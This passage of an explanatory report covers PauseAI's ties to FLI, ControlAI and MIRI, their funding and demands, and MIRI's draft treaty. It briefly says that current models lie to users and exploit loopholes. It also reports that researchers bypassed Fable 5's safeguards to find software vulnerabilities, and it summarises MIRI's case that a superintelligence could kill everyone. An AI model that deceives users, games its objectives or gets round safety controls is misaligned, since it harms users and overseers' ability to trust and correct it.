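# PauseAI's relations with FLI, ControlAI, MIRI and other AI safety advocacy groups

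## How PauseAI grew out of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter

PauseAI is an international volunteer movement that campaigns for a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems. Its members fear that humanity could die out if companies build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Other groups share this fear and also want strong limits on AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a think tank that has tried since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. ControlAI lobbies legislators, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls for an international halt to work towards superintelligence. An FLI open letter of March 2023 inspired PauseAI's name, and FLI later became PauseAI's largest funder.

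Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold out of worry about AI and started PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us* page. A handful of people came to the first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later, volunteers protested in thirteen countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul. Since February 2024 the movement has had a legal body, a Dutch foundation with charity status. PauseAI's *Legal Information* page lists Meindertsma as chairman of its unpaid three-member board. Maxime Fournes, who worked in deep learning for about ten years before building up the French chapter, is now chief executive.

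National chapters do much of PauseAI's visible work. Under the federation charter that PauseAI (2026) issued in March, they share a mission and message but otherwise have wide autonomy. They use the name under a licence that the centre can revoke. By June 2026 the federation had more than fifteen national groups, and about two hundred people a month were applying to volunteer, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. PauseAI US is a legally separate non-profit led by Holly Elmore, whose leadership PauseAI publicly disendorsed in 2026. Outsiders often confuse the two organisations, and PauseAI has not always made the distinction clear. Its *About Us* page still listed Elmore among the heads of national chapters after Fournes had become chief executive.

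### What FLI asked for

FLI published its letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly.

The Future of Life Institute's letter asked for a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue, as could the use of products already on the market. The pause would affect only the few companies able to train systems larger than GPT-4. As a measure, FLI suggested the amount of computation used in a training run, which most researchers accept as a rough proxy for how powerful the resulting system will be.

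FLI hoped AI companies would use a six-month pause to agree on safer ways to proceed. It believed that they would like to slow down but feared losing ground to one another. It also thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Its precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA worked out rules for resuming them.

FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and the heads of several AI non-profits. Within days more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed it, and Elon Musk's signature helped it get news coverage. Someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, pranksters added false names, and some of the real signatories publicly qualified their support.

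A year after its release, the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, but no company had paused. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, judged that the companies had if anything sped up. Governments had done more. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The AI Act, at least, was already under way, since FLI named it in March 2023 among the measures it had supported. Aguirre concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety on the companies, which was roughly the position Meindertsma had started from ten months earlier.

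### What PauseAI kept and what it changed

A reader of Elmore's Substack newsletter asked how PauseAI differed from FLI. Elmore replied that she got the name "pause" from FLI's letter and was inspired by the polls that followed, which showed high agreement with the idea of a pause. Otherwise, she wrote, the groups were "completely independent orgs", and PauseAI had from the beginning wanted an indefinite pause, until it was safe to resume. She added that FLI funds both PauseAI and PauseAI US.

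Her account is first-hand only for her own part, because Meindertsma founded the movement. But *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) also traces the international group's name to the letter. The polls may have mattered as much as the name, because FLI had sought signatures from experts and executives, while anyone hoping to build a mass movement needs some reason to think ordinary people would agree with it.

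The changes are clearest in an article that Barten and Meindertsma published in 2023, a few months after the letter. (Otto Barten runs the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about threats of human extinction, and now sits on PauseAI's board.) Like FLI, they set the threshold at GPT-4 and measured it by computation, but they added that regulators would adjust the limit as algorithms improved, since more efficient algorithms let developers get a stronger model from the same amount of computation.

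The rest is a different proposal. Governments would prohibit the training, with no end date. Developers could go further only once regulators were convinced that a given model would not risk an AI takeover or an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. Systems that did carry such a risk would be allowed only after researchers had "decisively solved" the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Barten and Meindertsma also wanted harder and vaguer questions answered first, such as whose values a superintelligence should follow and how to limit unforeseen side effects. The ban on the riskiest systems could therefore last for decades.

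They also had a sequence in mind, in which the United States and Britain, home to the leading laboratories, could first act alone on very short notice. A treaty would come next, perhaps at the British summit that autumn and preferably with China taking part, and in the longer run governments would control the hardware. PauseAI has since dropped the first step. It now asks for a binding international treaty and "never a unilateral pause", as da Rui and Fournes put it, partly to answer the objection that China would win if the West stopped. Each change in its demand since 2023 has moved it further from a voluntary pause by a few companies.

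PauseAI campaigned for a pause through street protests, first at Microsoft's office and later at those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past AI companies' London offices in a protest that PauseAI organised with groups concerned about AI's present-day harms. Da Rui and Fournes see the protests as a way to show politicians how many people care and how seriously.

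### The money

In September 2025 PauseAI told its supporters that FLI had given it a grant. It didn't disclose the amount, but the money was enough for PauseAI to advertise four paid posts: a policy director, a community manager, and leads for the British and French chapters. Goldman reported that by April 2026 FLI was the movement's largest funder.

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in total between its founding and the middle of 2026, a small sum for AI safety. Fournes put the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) spending for 2024 alone at $17 million, about 28 times as much in a third of the time. FLI can also spend without first raising the money. It did only limited fundraising in 2025 and covered the rest of its costs from funds that work as an endowment.

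In June 2026 da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI's money would last only until October. They said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. The larger sum would include a fundraiser, so that PauseAI would never again be "one grant away from closing". The British chapter was already in trouble. Miller, its director, wrote that PauseAI had paid all the chapter's costs, around £100,000 a year, but could promise nothing after the end of June. In its own appeal, PauseAI UK reported having about three months' money in hand. PauseAI's federal model makes such shortages more likely, because each national chapter is to become a separate legal entity and raise its own funds. So far only the French chapter supports itself, with more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll.

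PauseAI remained active after October. Its French chapter called a march in Paris for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand a treaty, as Boero (2026) reported beforehand in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*. A week after that date, around 1,000 people came to what PauseAI described as its largest rally yet, according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. The turnout is good evidence that the movement was still active, but it reveals little about PauseAI's finances, since volunteers can march even if no one is paid. It is unclear whether FLI or anyone else filled the funding gap. Grassroots groups were still short of money in late November, when Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, called them "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety.

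FLI's money probably did not shape what PauseAI asks for. Barten and Meindertsma set out the open-ended, government-enforced pause in 2023, two years before FLI's 2025 grant. An earlier FLI grant is possible, because PauseAI had found the money to hire two contractors before its first training conference, in June 2025, and da Rui and Fournes do not name the donor. But PauseAI had no foundation that could receive a grant before 2024, so a grant to the foundation would still have come after the demand.

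In the month it announced the grant, PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from its public statement, moving further from the six-month pause FLI originally called for. That change is better evidence of its aims than its assurance in the grant announcement that its goal "remains the same", which any organisation would offer.

PauseAI's charter of March 2026, written after it took FLI's money, fits this view less well. The charter calls for a pause until "binding international safety standards are in place". That is a weaker condition than the one in PauseAI's public statement, which is knowing how to build the systems safely, because governments could agree on standards before the technical problem was solved. But FLI is unlikely to have caused the change, since five months earlier it had itself called for an open-ended ban on superintelligence, with conditions at least as strict as those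 in PauseAI's statement. A better explanation seems to be that PauseAI's new leaders were writing for a general audience. The grant most clearly affected what PauseAI could afford to do, though a group that close to closing has a reason to avoid quarrels with its main donor, whatever either side intends.

### Two statements, two lists of names

FLI issued that call, its *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. By then it had dropped the 2023 letter's request for a pause of fixed length and moved much closer to PauseAI's position.

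| Text | What would stop | Who would act | When the stop would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI companies, or governments if the companies would not | After at least six months |
| PauseAI's statement, wording of September 2025 | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | Governments, by treaty | When people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control |
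| FLI's statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | When there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in |

The biggest remaining difference is in what each group would ban. A treaty on PauseAI's terms would stop work on the next generation of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Under FLI's ban, companies could keep training larger models as long as they fell short of superintelligence, and FLI did not say how anyone would recognise that line before crossing it. FLI also wants the public's consent before anyone builds a superintelligence, while PauseAI wants democratic control over the systems themselves.

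FLI's statement drew tens of thousands of signatures within days, compared with the little over 700 that PauseAI had reported the month before. FLI's signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

In the comments under da Rui and Fournes's appeal, a member of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, cited a CeSIA survey to argue that people agree AI should slow down. Yet people seem not to want to associate with PauseAI, the commenter wrote, which suggests that it has a low reputation. The commenter called this perhaps the most important criticism of PauseAI, and suggested that advocacy groups may simply have less status than research groups, or that it may be unwise for a group to put its ultimate demand in its name. The commenter still thought PauseAI well worth funding and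 praised its work in France.

Fournes replied that the critic was confusing low reputation with low reach. FLI has far more money to find signatories and a wider network of prominent people. He added that experts such as Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect a middle-ground position, and that this distance hides some of the group's support.

The first half of the reply is convincing on raw numbers, but the second half concedes part of the critic's point. If Bengio will sign for FLI but avoids PauseAI to protect his standing, then association with PauseAI has a drawback that a larger budget would not remove. Fournes more or less granted this, saying that one could describe it as advocacy having lower status than research.

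The difference between the two statements may largely explain why some prominent people keep away from PauseAI. The statement against superintelligence opposes something that does not yet exist, while PauseAI's demands that several of the world's richest companies stop what they are doing now. PauseAI's chapters have attracted prominent signatories when they asked for less. Sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, and 152 professors in Germany backed a statement in favour of "red lines" for AI. Russell, whom FLI had consulted on the 2023 letter, also gave the keynote at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026. This suggests that PauseAI's demand deters people more than its reputation does, although the two are hard to separate because the group is named after its demand.

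The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a broader statement from March in favour of keeping humans in charge of AI, include FLI, ControlAI, American trade unions and Christian groups. Their logos include one labelled "Pause AI", which could belong to either PauseAI or PauseAI US.

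## ControlAI: lobbying legislators and organising voters

ControlAI, another of the organisations behind that declaration, tries to prevent superintelligence by persuading legislators one at a time. It started in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up that Connor Leahy ran, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. In its early campaigns, it flew a blimp over the Bletchley summit, criticised the draft EU AI Act and lobbied for measures against deepfakes. Unlike PauseAI, it doesn't hold demonstrations.

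The policies ControlAI now promotes come from *A Narrow Path*, its proposal for keeping humanity in control of AI, and from shorter briefs for individual countries. Under the briefs, a government would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, along with dangerous abilities that could lead to it, such as hacking and automated AI research. Companies would need a licence to develop advanced AI, and before running a system, they would have to show that it would not use a forbidden ability.

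ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out how to get such policies adopted. Under the plan, campaigners tell everyone who matters in a democracy, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, about the risk and ask each to take a public position. ControlAI calls the plan obvious and considers it a massive failure that nobody had seriously tried it.

ControlAI began its lobbying in Britain. In December 2024, with no contacts in Parliament, it started sending politicians cold emails offering a briefing. After the briefing, it asked them to sign a short statement. Signatories cite the experts who have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They praise specialised AI, warn that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

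By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three full-time staff did the work. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and puts ControlAI at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that lgonza considers probably the closest match, took about five and a half years to reach 246 politicians. The comparison needs some caution, because lgonza belongs to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The count is easier to trust because ControlAI publishes the names.

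The campaign has also led to some activity in Parliament. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, which the Commons had not considered by early May.

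ControlAI has since taken the method to Canada, Germany and the United States, where Leahy now directs its work. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers, with only one employee each in Canada and Germany. Its Canadian briefings led to parliamentary hearings at which people from MIRI and FLI also testified. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, gives a later total of more than 400 lawmakers in the four countries, and more than 30 Canadian supporters. ControlAI plans to work in every G7 country.

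In Britain, though, the number of supporters seems to have levelled off. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) put it at 112 in February. It was 125 in early May and still "more than 125" at the end of July, when Ahmed (2026) reported on the campaign in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* ControlAI may have run out of politicians who were easy to persuade. It may also have moved its effort from signatures to legislation, its announced British goal for 2026.

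### How its demands compare with PauseAI's

ControlAI's stated demands are narrower than PauseAI's. It would prohibit superintelligence and some of the abilities that lead to it, and license other advanced AI, while PauseAI would stop the training of all the most powerful general systems. But hacking is one of the abilities ControlAI would prohibit, and some models are already very good at it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos 5 model can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. A government that followed ControlAI's briefs literally would probably have to stop some of the work that PauseAI wants to stop.

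The groups differ more clearly over whether national measures should come before a treaty. ControlAI wants individual countries to adopt its measures and then build support for a treaty. PauseAI began with a similar sequence but now wants a treaty from the start. However, ControlAI adapts its approach to the country. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* records that ControlAI's supporters in Canada have signed a statement asking their government to negotiate an international ban on superintelligence.

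The text British politicians have signed is much milder than either group's full programme. It calls for neither a ban nor a pause, so a politician who wants more AI can still support it. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, told Ahmed that success would mean official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. PauseAI would find the second goal awkward to campaign for, given its name. The mild wording probably helps explain how ControlAI got 125 signatures, but it also means that the signatories can't all be assumed to support a ban.

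### Reformers and change agents

PauseAI regards ControlAI as a partner with a different job. Da Rui and Fournes explain this division of labour using the ideas of Bill Moyer, a social movement strategist, who argued that a lasting movement needs people in four roles and tends to stall if one role is missing or crowds out the others.

In this scheme, citizens understand the problem and treat worry about it as normal. Da Rui and Fournes place experts such as Hinton and Russell in this group, along with people who explain AI risk to the public. Reformers brief politicians and draft policy from inside institutions. Da Rui and Fournes assign this role to ControlAI and MIRI. Rebels force the issue onto the public agenda through defiance. Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, fits that description.

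In Moyer's scheme, PauseAI sees itself as the change agent, whose job is to organise citizens into a constituency of voters whom politicians can see, count and expect to remember the issue at an election. Its protests may make it look like a rebel, but their purpose is to make that constituency visible. Da Rui and Fournes admit that the scheme is a rule of thumb.

They illustrate the need for a change agent with an imaginary meeting. An expert from ControlAI goes to Brussels and gives a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) an excellent briefing. By the end, the MEP more or less believes that AI could soon cause a catastrophe, but she does nothing. To act, she would have to use up political capital, oppose an industry that her own government is courting, and move before colleagues who would rather wait. None of her voters has raised the subject, so she goes back to the issues they do write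 to her about.

If many of her constituents have been telling her for six months before the meeting that they care about AI risk, the expert makes the same case, but she can now safely act on it. The constituents' letters only have to show that many people care enough to write, because the expert supplies the argument. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares the MEP to a fund manager, whose clients forgive losses when the whole market falls but leave if only their manager loses money.

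There is some evidence for this account. At PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. This is weak evidence, since a politician might say the same to be polite without promising anything. At the same conference Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI to restrict development beyond certain levels of capability, apparently without pressure from voters.

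ControlAI's record in Britain is a better test. About half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a briefing. lgonza estimates that emails from the public brought in only five to ten of the 125 signatures. ControlAI gives the public more credit on its home page, but it is also asking visitors there to write to their representatives. Many British politicians, then, will sign a warning about human extinction after one good conversation, which makes them less timid than the imaginary MEP.

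Signing a statement commits a legislator to little, though, and by May 2026 the campaign had produced no law. Ministers usually decide which bills Parliament passes, and they hear mostly from industry and its allies. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with these groups from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. PauseAI's argument is much stronger for ministers than for backbenchers, because a minister who introduces a bill has to be ready for a long fight with the companies.

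Two of the older campaigns in lgonza's comparison suggest that lobbying legislators and organising voters both matter. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began a campaign in which some 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. The government announced a climate bill eighteen months later, and it became law in 2008. Greenpeace collected more than 223,000 pledges from voters in 2023, but this led to only modest direct contact with politicians. Voters' concern doesn't turn into commitments from politicians unless someone asks for them, which ControlAI is good at doing.

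A movement may also be hard to steer. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that people join a movement for its specific demands and judge its success by them, so changing those demands can feel like betrayal and split the group. Leicht thinks AI safety will have to change its demands. Fournes partly answers this by saying that PauseAI's real product is a large body of voters who understand the risk, and that they would help pass many good policies besides a pause, such as "red lines" or an international AI agency. But he also says that a movement needs one clear demand to hold it together, which is close to Leicht's point. If ControlAI won a licensing law that let training continue, some PauseAI members might well see it as a defeat.

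### The "Fable ban"

The CeSIA member who raised PauseAI's low reputation also doubted that politicians need strong incentives to act, and offered the "Fable ban", a US government order against two of Anthropic's AI models, as a counterexample. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the government barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

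The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. "Ban" is a loose word for the order, because it restricted who could use two finished models for eighteen days but did not stop anyone from training new ones.

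The CeSIA member could see no public campaign behind the order and no gain in reputation for the officials who issued it. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say that policymakers never act without public pressure, and said that PauseAI had not meant to claim this. His narrower claim was that even sympathetic politicians would not pursue a lasting international pause unless something pushed them, because it would hurt a powerful industry and limit governments' own ambitions. He added that if an executive acts overnight without voters' support, another can reverse the decision just as quickly.

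The concession was right, but the example does not refute the narrower claim, because an emergency order against one company's products is little evidence of how governments would come to sign and keep a treaty. The order's quick end is weaker support for Fournes than it looks, because officials lifted it once Anthropic had dealt with the problem that prompted it, and nothing suggests they meant it to last.

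Da Rui and Fournes themselves mention a more difficult case, the international moratorium on human cloning, which governments reached without a strong constituency behind it. They answer that companies and governments have much stronger reasons to pursue AI. That seems right, since no country's economic plans depended on cloning people. But their answer makes public pressure a counterweight to industry, which is a more modest role than a precondition for any treaty.

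There may also be easier ways to apply pressure. The CeSIA member suggested that opinion surveys can already show legislators and election candidates what the public thinks, though they impress administrators less. But surveys can't show whether people will remember the issue when they vote, and PauseAI hopes to prove that they will by organising them.

### Shared work in Britain and Germany

In practice, PauseAI does a lot of the work that reformers do. Later in 2026, when interest in AI safety surged, Fournes urged people in the field to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and policymakers. He wrote that cold emails offering a briefing had "a surprisingly high likelihood of success". ControlAI had based its British campaign on such emails.

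PauseAI UK had also gathered signatures from about 60 politicians in more than ten parties for its August 2025 open letter about Google DeepMind's voluntary safety commitments. *Time* magazine's article on the letter established that the company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, the institute got early access to the next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

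The timing is suggestive, but DeepMind may have had other reasons. ControlAI's statement has about twice as many signatures and asks for a law that would bind every company. PauseAI UK's request was easier to grant because it asked one company to keep a promise it had already made.

Both groups have tried to amend the cybersecurity bill. While ControlAI's supporters sought emergency shutdown powers, PauseAI UK was working on an amendment to keep the AI Security Institute informed of cyberattacks that use AI in new ways, although PauseAI says it doesn't typically write policy. The UK chapter had also proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, helped to organise it and drafted some of the speeches.

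PauseAI's German chapter works closely with ControlAI, one of the chapter's leaders wrote in June 2026. The leader said that the chapter's main lobbyist does much the same work as ControlAI, and that both organisations had just attended an event at the Bundestag, the national parliament. The chapter has briefed more than 40 Bundestag members. ControlAI had only one employee in Germany that spring, so each group had good reason to want the other's help.

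Leahy spoke at the first PauseCon, PauseAI's training conference, in London in June 2025. A software developer found a video of the talk in January 2026, joined PauseAI because of it, and by March had left his job to volunteer full time. In September 2025, PauseAI UK and ControlAI held a joint launch party for a book by two leaders of MIRI.

### Who is organising the public?

The groups compete most over the role PauseAI claims for itself. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that, as far as they could tell, only PauseAI was building the infrastructure for a social movement across continents. The CeSIA member called this "mostly true" but said ControlAI was doing it too.

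ControlAI is well ahead of PauseAI in getting voters to contact their representatives. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people had used ControlAI's online tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. PauseAI's first campaign across its national chapters, which began around the same time, produced thousands of emails in fourteen countries. In *How to Help*, ControlAI also promises a call with advice to anyone who has contacted more than five public officials. Torchbearer Community, the group lgonza belongs to, trains volunteers in ControlAI's method.

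Fournes sees these activities as complementary to PauseAI's but "shallower", which he said he meant as a description, not an insult. He considers getting people to sign a statement or subscribe to a newsletter the visible top layer. PauseAI tries to build the layer beneath it, made up of people who take responsibility for the issue and bring in others they know. He also said ControlAI's budget is about ten times PauseAI's, but gave no figure.

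ControlAI's British results give him some support. Its subscribers there sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates yielded five to ten signatures. However, PauseAI uses the same shallow method, with a tool that lets a supporter send a representative a personalised email in under a minute. The main difference is that PauseAI can then offer the supporter training and a local group to join. It has yet to show that a few committed volunteers can move a politician further than ControlAI's mass of emails.

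Despite its claim to work across continents, PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, and in the United States the name belongs to PauseAI US. ControlAI works in only four countries, but one is the United States, where about three-quarters of the more than 200,000 people on its mailing list live.

One reader of da Rui and Fournes's appeal gave this as the main reason for not having donated to PauseAI. The reader guessed that a treaty was about three times as likely if American rather than Australian policymakers initiated it, but admitted to having no evidence for the number. An Australian volunteer replied that other governments can pressure Washington and Beijing, but agreed that approaching American policymakers directly would be best. He wrote that he could not do that himself as an Australian, but that he worked alongside people from ControlAI who could.

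## MIRI's call for an international halt and PauseAI's support for it

MIRI asks policymakers for an enforced international halt to work towards superintelligence, which could last for decades and is more drastic than what ControlAI asks for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 with nearly the opposite aim, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, according to its January 2024 strategy update. They assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. It started a new research programme in 2017, but in December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that the effort had "largely failed".

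### From alignment research to "shut it down"

On 29 March 2023 Yudkowsky explained in TIME why he had not signed FLI's letter. He respected the signatories and thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its current abilities, and that making a superhuman system safe could well take half as long. He added that researchers would have to succeed on the first serious attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

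Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track the sale of AI chips, and keep lowering the limit on computation as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied two days later that he meant conventional strikes, to which a nuclear power might respond with nuclear weapons. One of the essay's editors, who later joined MIRI, called the wording a mistake.

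Yudkowsky did not expect governments to do any of this. But the essay was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and many non-specialists reacted more sensibly than MIRI had expected. Other events of 2023 also suggested that people were open to such warnings. Hinton and Bengio began to warn about AI in public, and the majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking everyone how likely AI was to cause a doomsday.

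MIRI therefore moved policy and communications ahead of research. It had become more hopeful about agreements to hold back frontier AI "for a very long time", according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). Its leaders still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but they thought every other plan they knew of was even less likely to. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought MIRI was best at research, and she expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation over the next one to three years. She was right that regulation would be slow, since no government has ordered a halt, but the companies have not stopped either.

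For 2026, MIRI planned to produce less new material and to help other people use its existing material to warn their own audiences (MIRI, 2025). It also planned to respond more to the news, and has since started a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch. MIRI told prospective donors that its chief executive Malo Bourgon, Soares and the researchers on its technical governance team hold most of its meetings with policymakers.

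MIRI has much more money for this work than PauseAI. Its December 2025 fundraiser raised about $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported further gifts of $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz's gift alone is more than sixteen times what PauseAI spent in its first three years.

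### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a general audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current techniques and understanding, humanity will die out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from this thesis and makes a similar argument.

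An automated training process, rather than code written by engineers, determines how a modern AI system behaves. The process sets as many as trillions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why the system did something, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. AI systems are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, and current models lie to users and exploit loopholes despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. Once AI systems can do AI research, they could produce something far more intelligent than people within months or a few years. If its goals did not specifically include human survival, it could kill everyone to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing those goals. The hardest alignment problems would probably appear only at that stage, when people could no longer recover from a mistake.

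This argument depends heavily on researchers not solving alignment in time. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update thought they might solve it within ten years. The commenter compared them to the late nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether until Einstein found a better set of concepts. The commenter also argued that perhaps ten to twenty people had tried original approaches to alignment, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. This is a fair objection to the book's confidence, but it gives no reason to count on a breakthrough before the companies build a superintelligence.

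Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are far too certain in their book could therefore still support the treaty.

### The draft treaty

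In 2024, alongside its call for a halt, MIRI made the milder request that governments and companies prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development later. By the time of the book, it no longer thought this was enough. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's companion site, advises against merely keeping the option of a halt open, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

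The fuller draft by Scher and colleagues, who belong to MIRI's technical governance team, would prohibit anyone from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that many to train. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would have to hand over their code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

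Governments would enforce these limits mainly through AI chips. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. This threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of that size would be of little use for evading them. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

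Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Scher (2025) also acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that inspectors may struggle to distinguish harmless uses of AI from dangerous ones.

The most unusual part of the draft is its ban on research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²² operations what now takes 10²⁴, without needing approval. Limits on computation would then have to cover ordinary consumer computers. They consider this morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They admit that restricting research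 is normally a bad idea, but think it could work here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China would lead the coalition. If the United States stopped alone, the most advanced Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both stopped without global enforcement, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Countries outside the agreement would therefore lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. A country that still tried to build a superintelligence would face sanctions, and then whatever other means members chose to disrupt the project. This wording is more diplomatic than Yudkowsky's talk of airstrikes, but it does not rule them out.

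Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI and America's technological lead, could expose secrets to foreign inspectors, and would create powers that an authoritarian government might abuse. But they argue that the current race could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. They also concede that the political will for a treaty does not yet exist, and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. MIRI has since tried to show that China might agree to a treaty. In October 2026 it updated a memo collecting statements by Chinese officials and prominent figures in favour of international coordination on AI.

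They believed the limits would be sufficient if governments adopted them in late 2025. By their estimate of algorithmic progress, a developer could now match DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding the limit. The draft lets its technical body lower the limit, but each year of delay makes a lower limit more necessary and monitoring harder.

### How PauseAI's proposal differs

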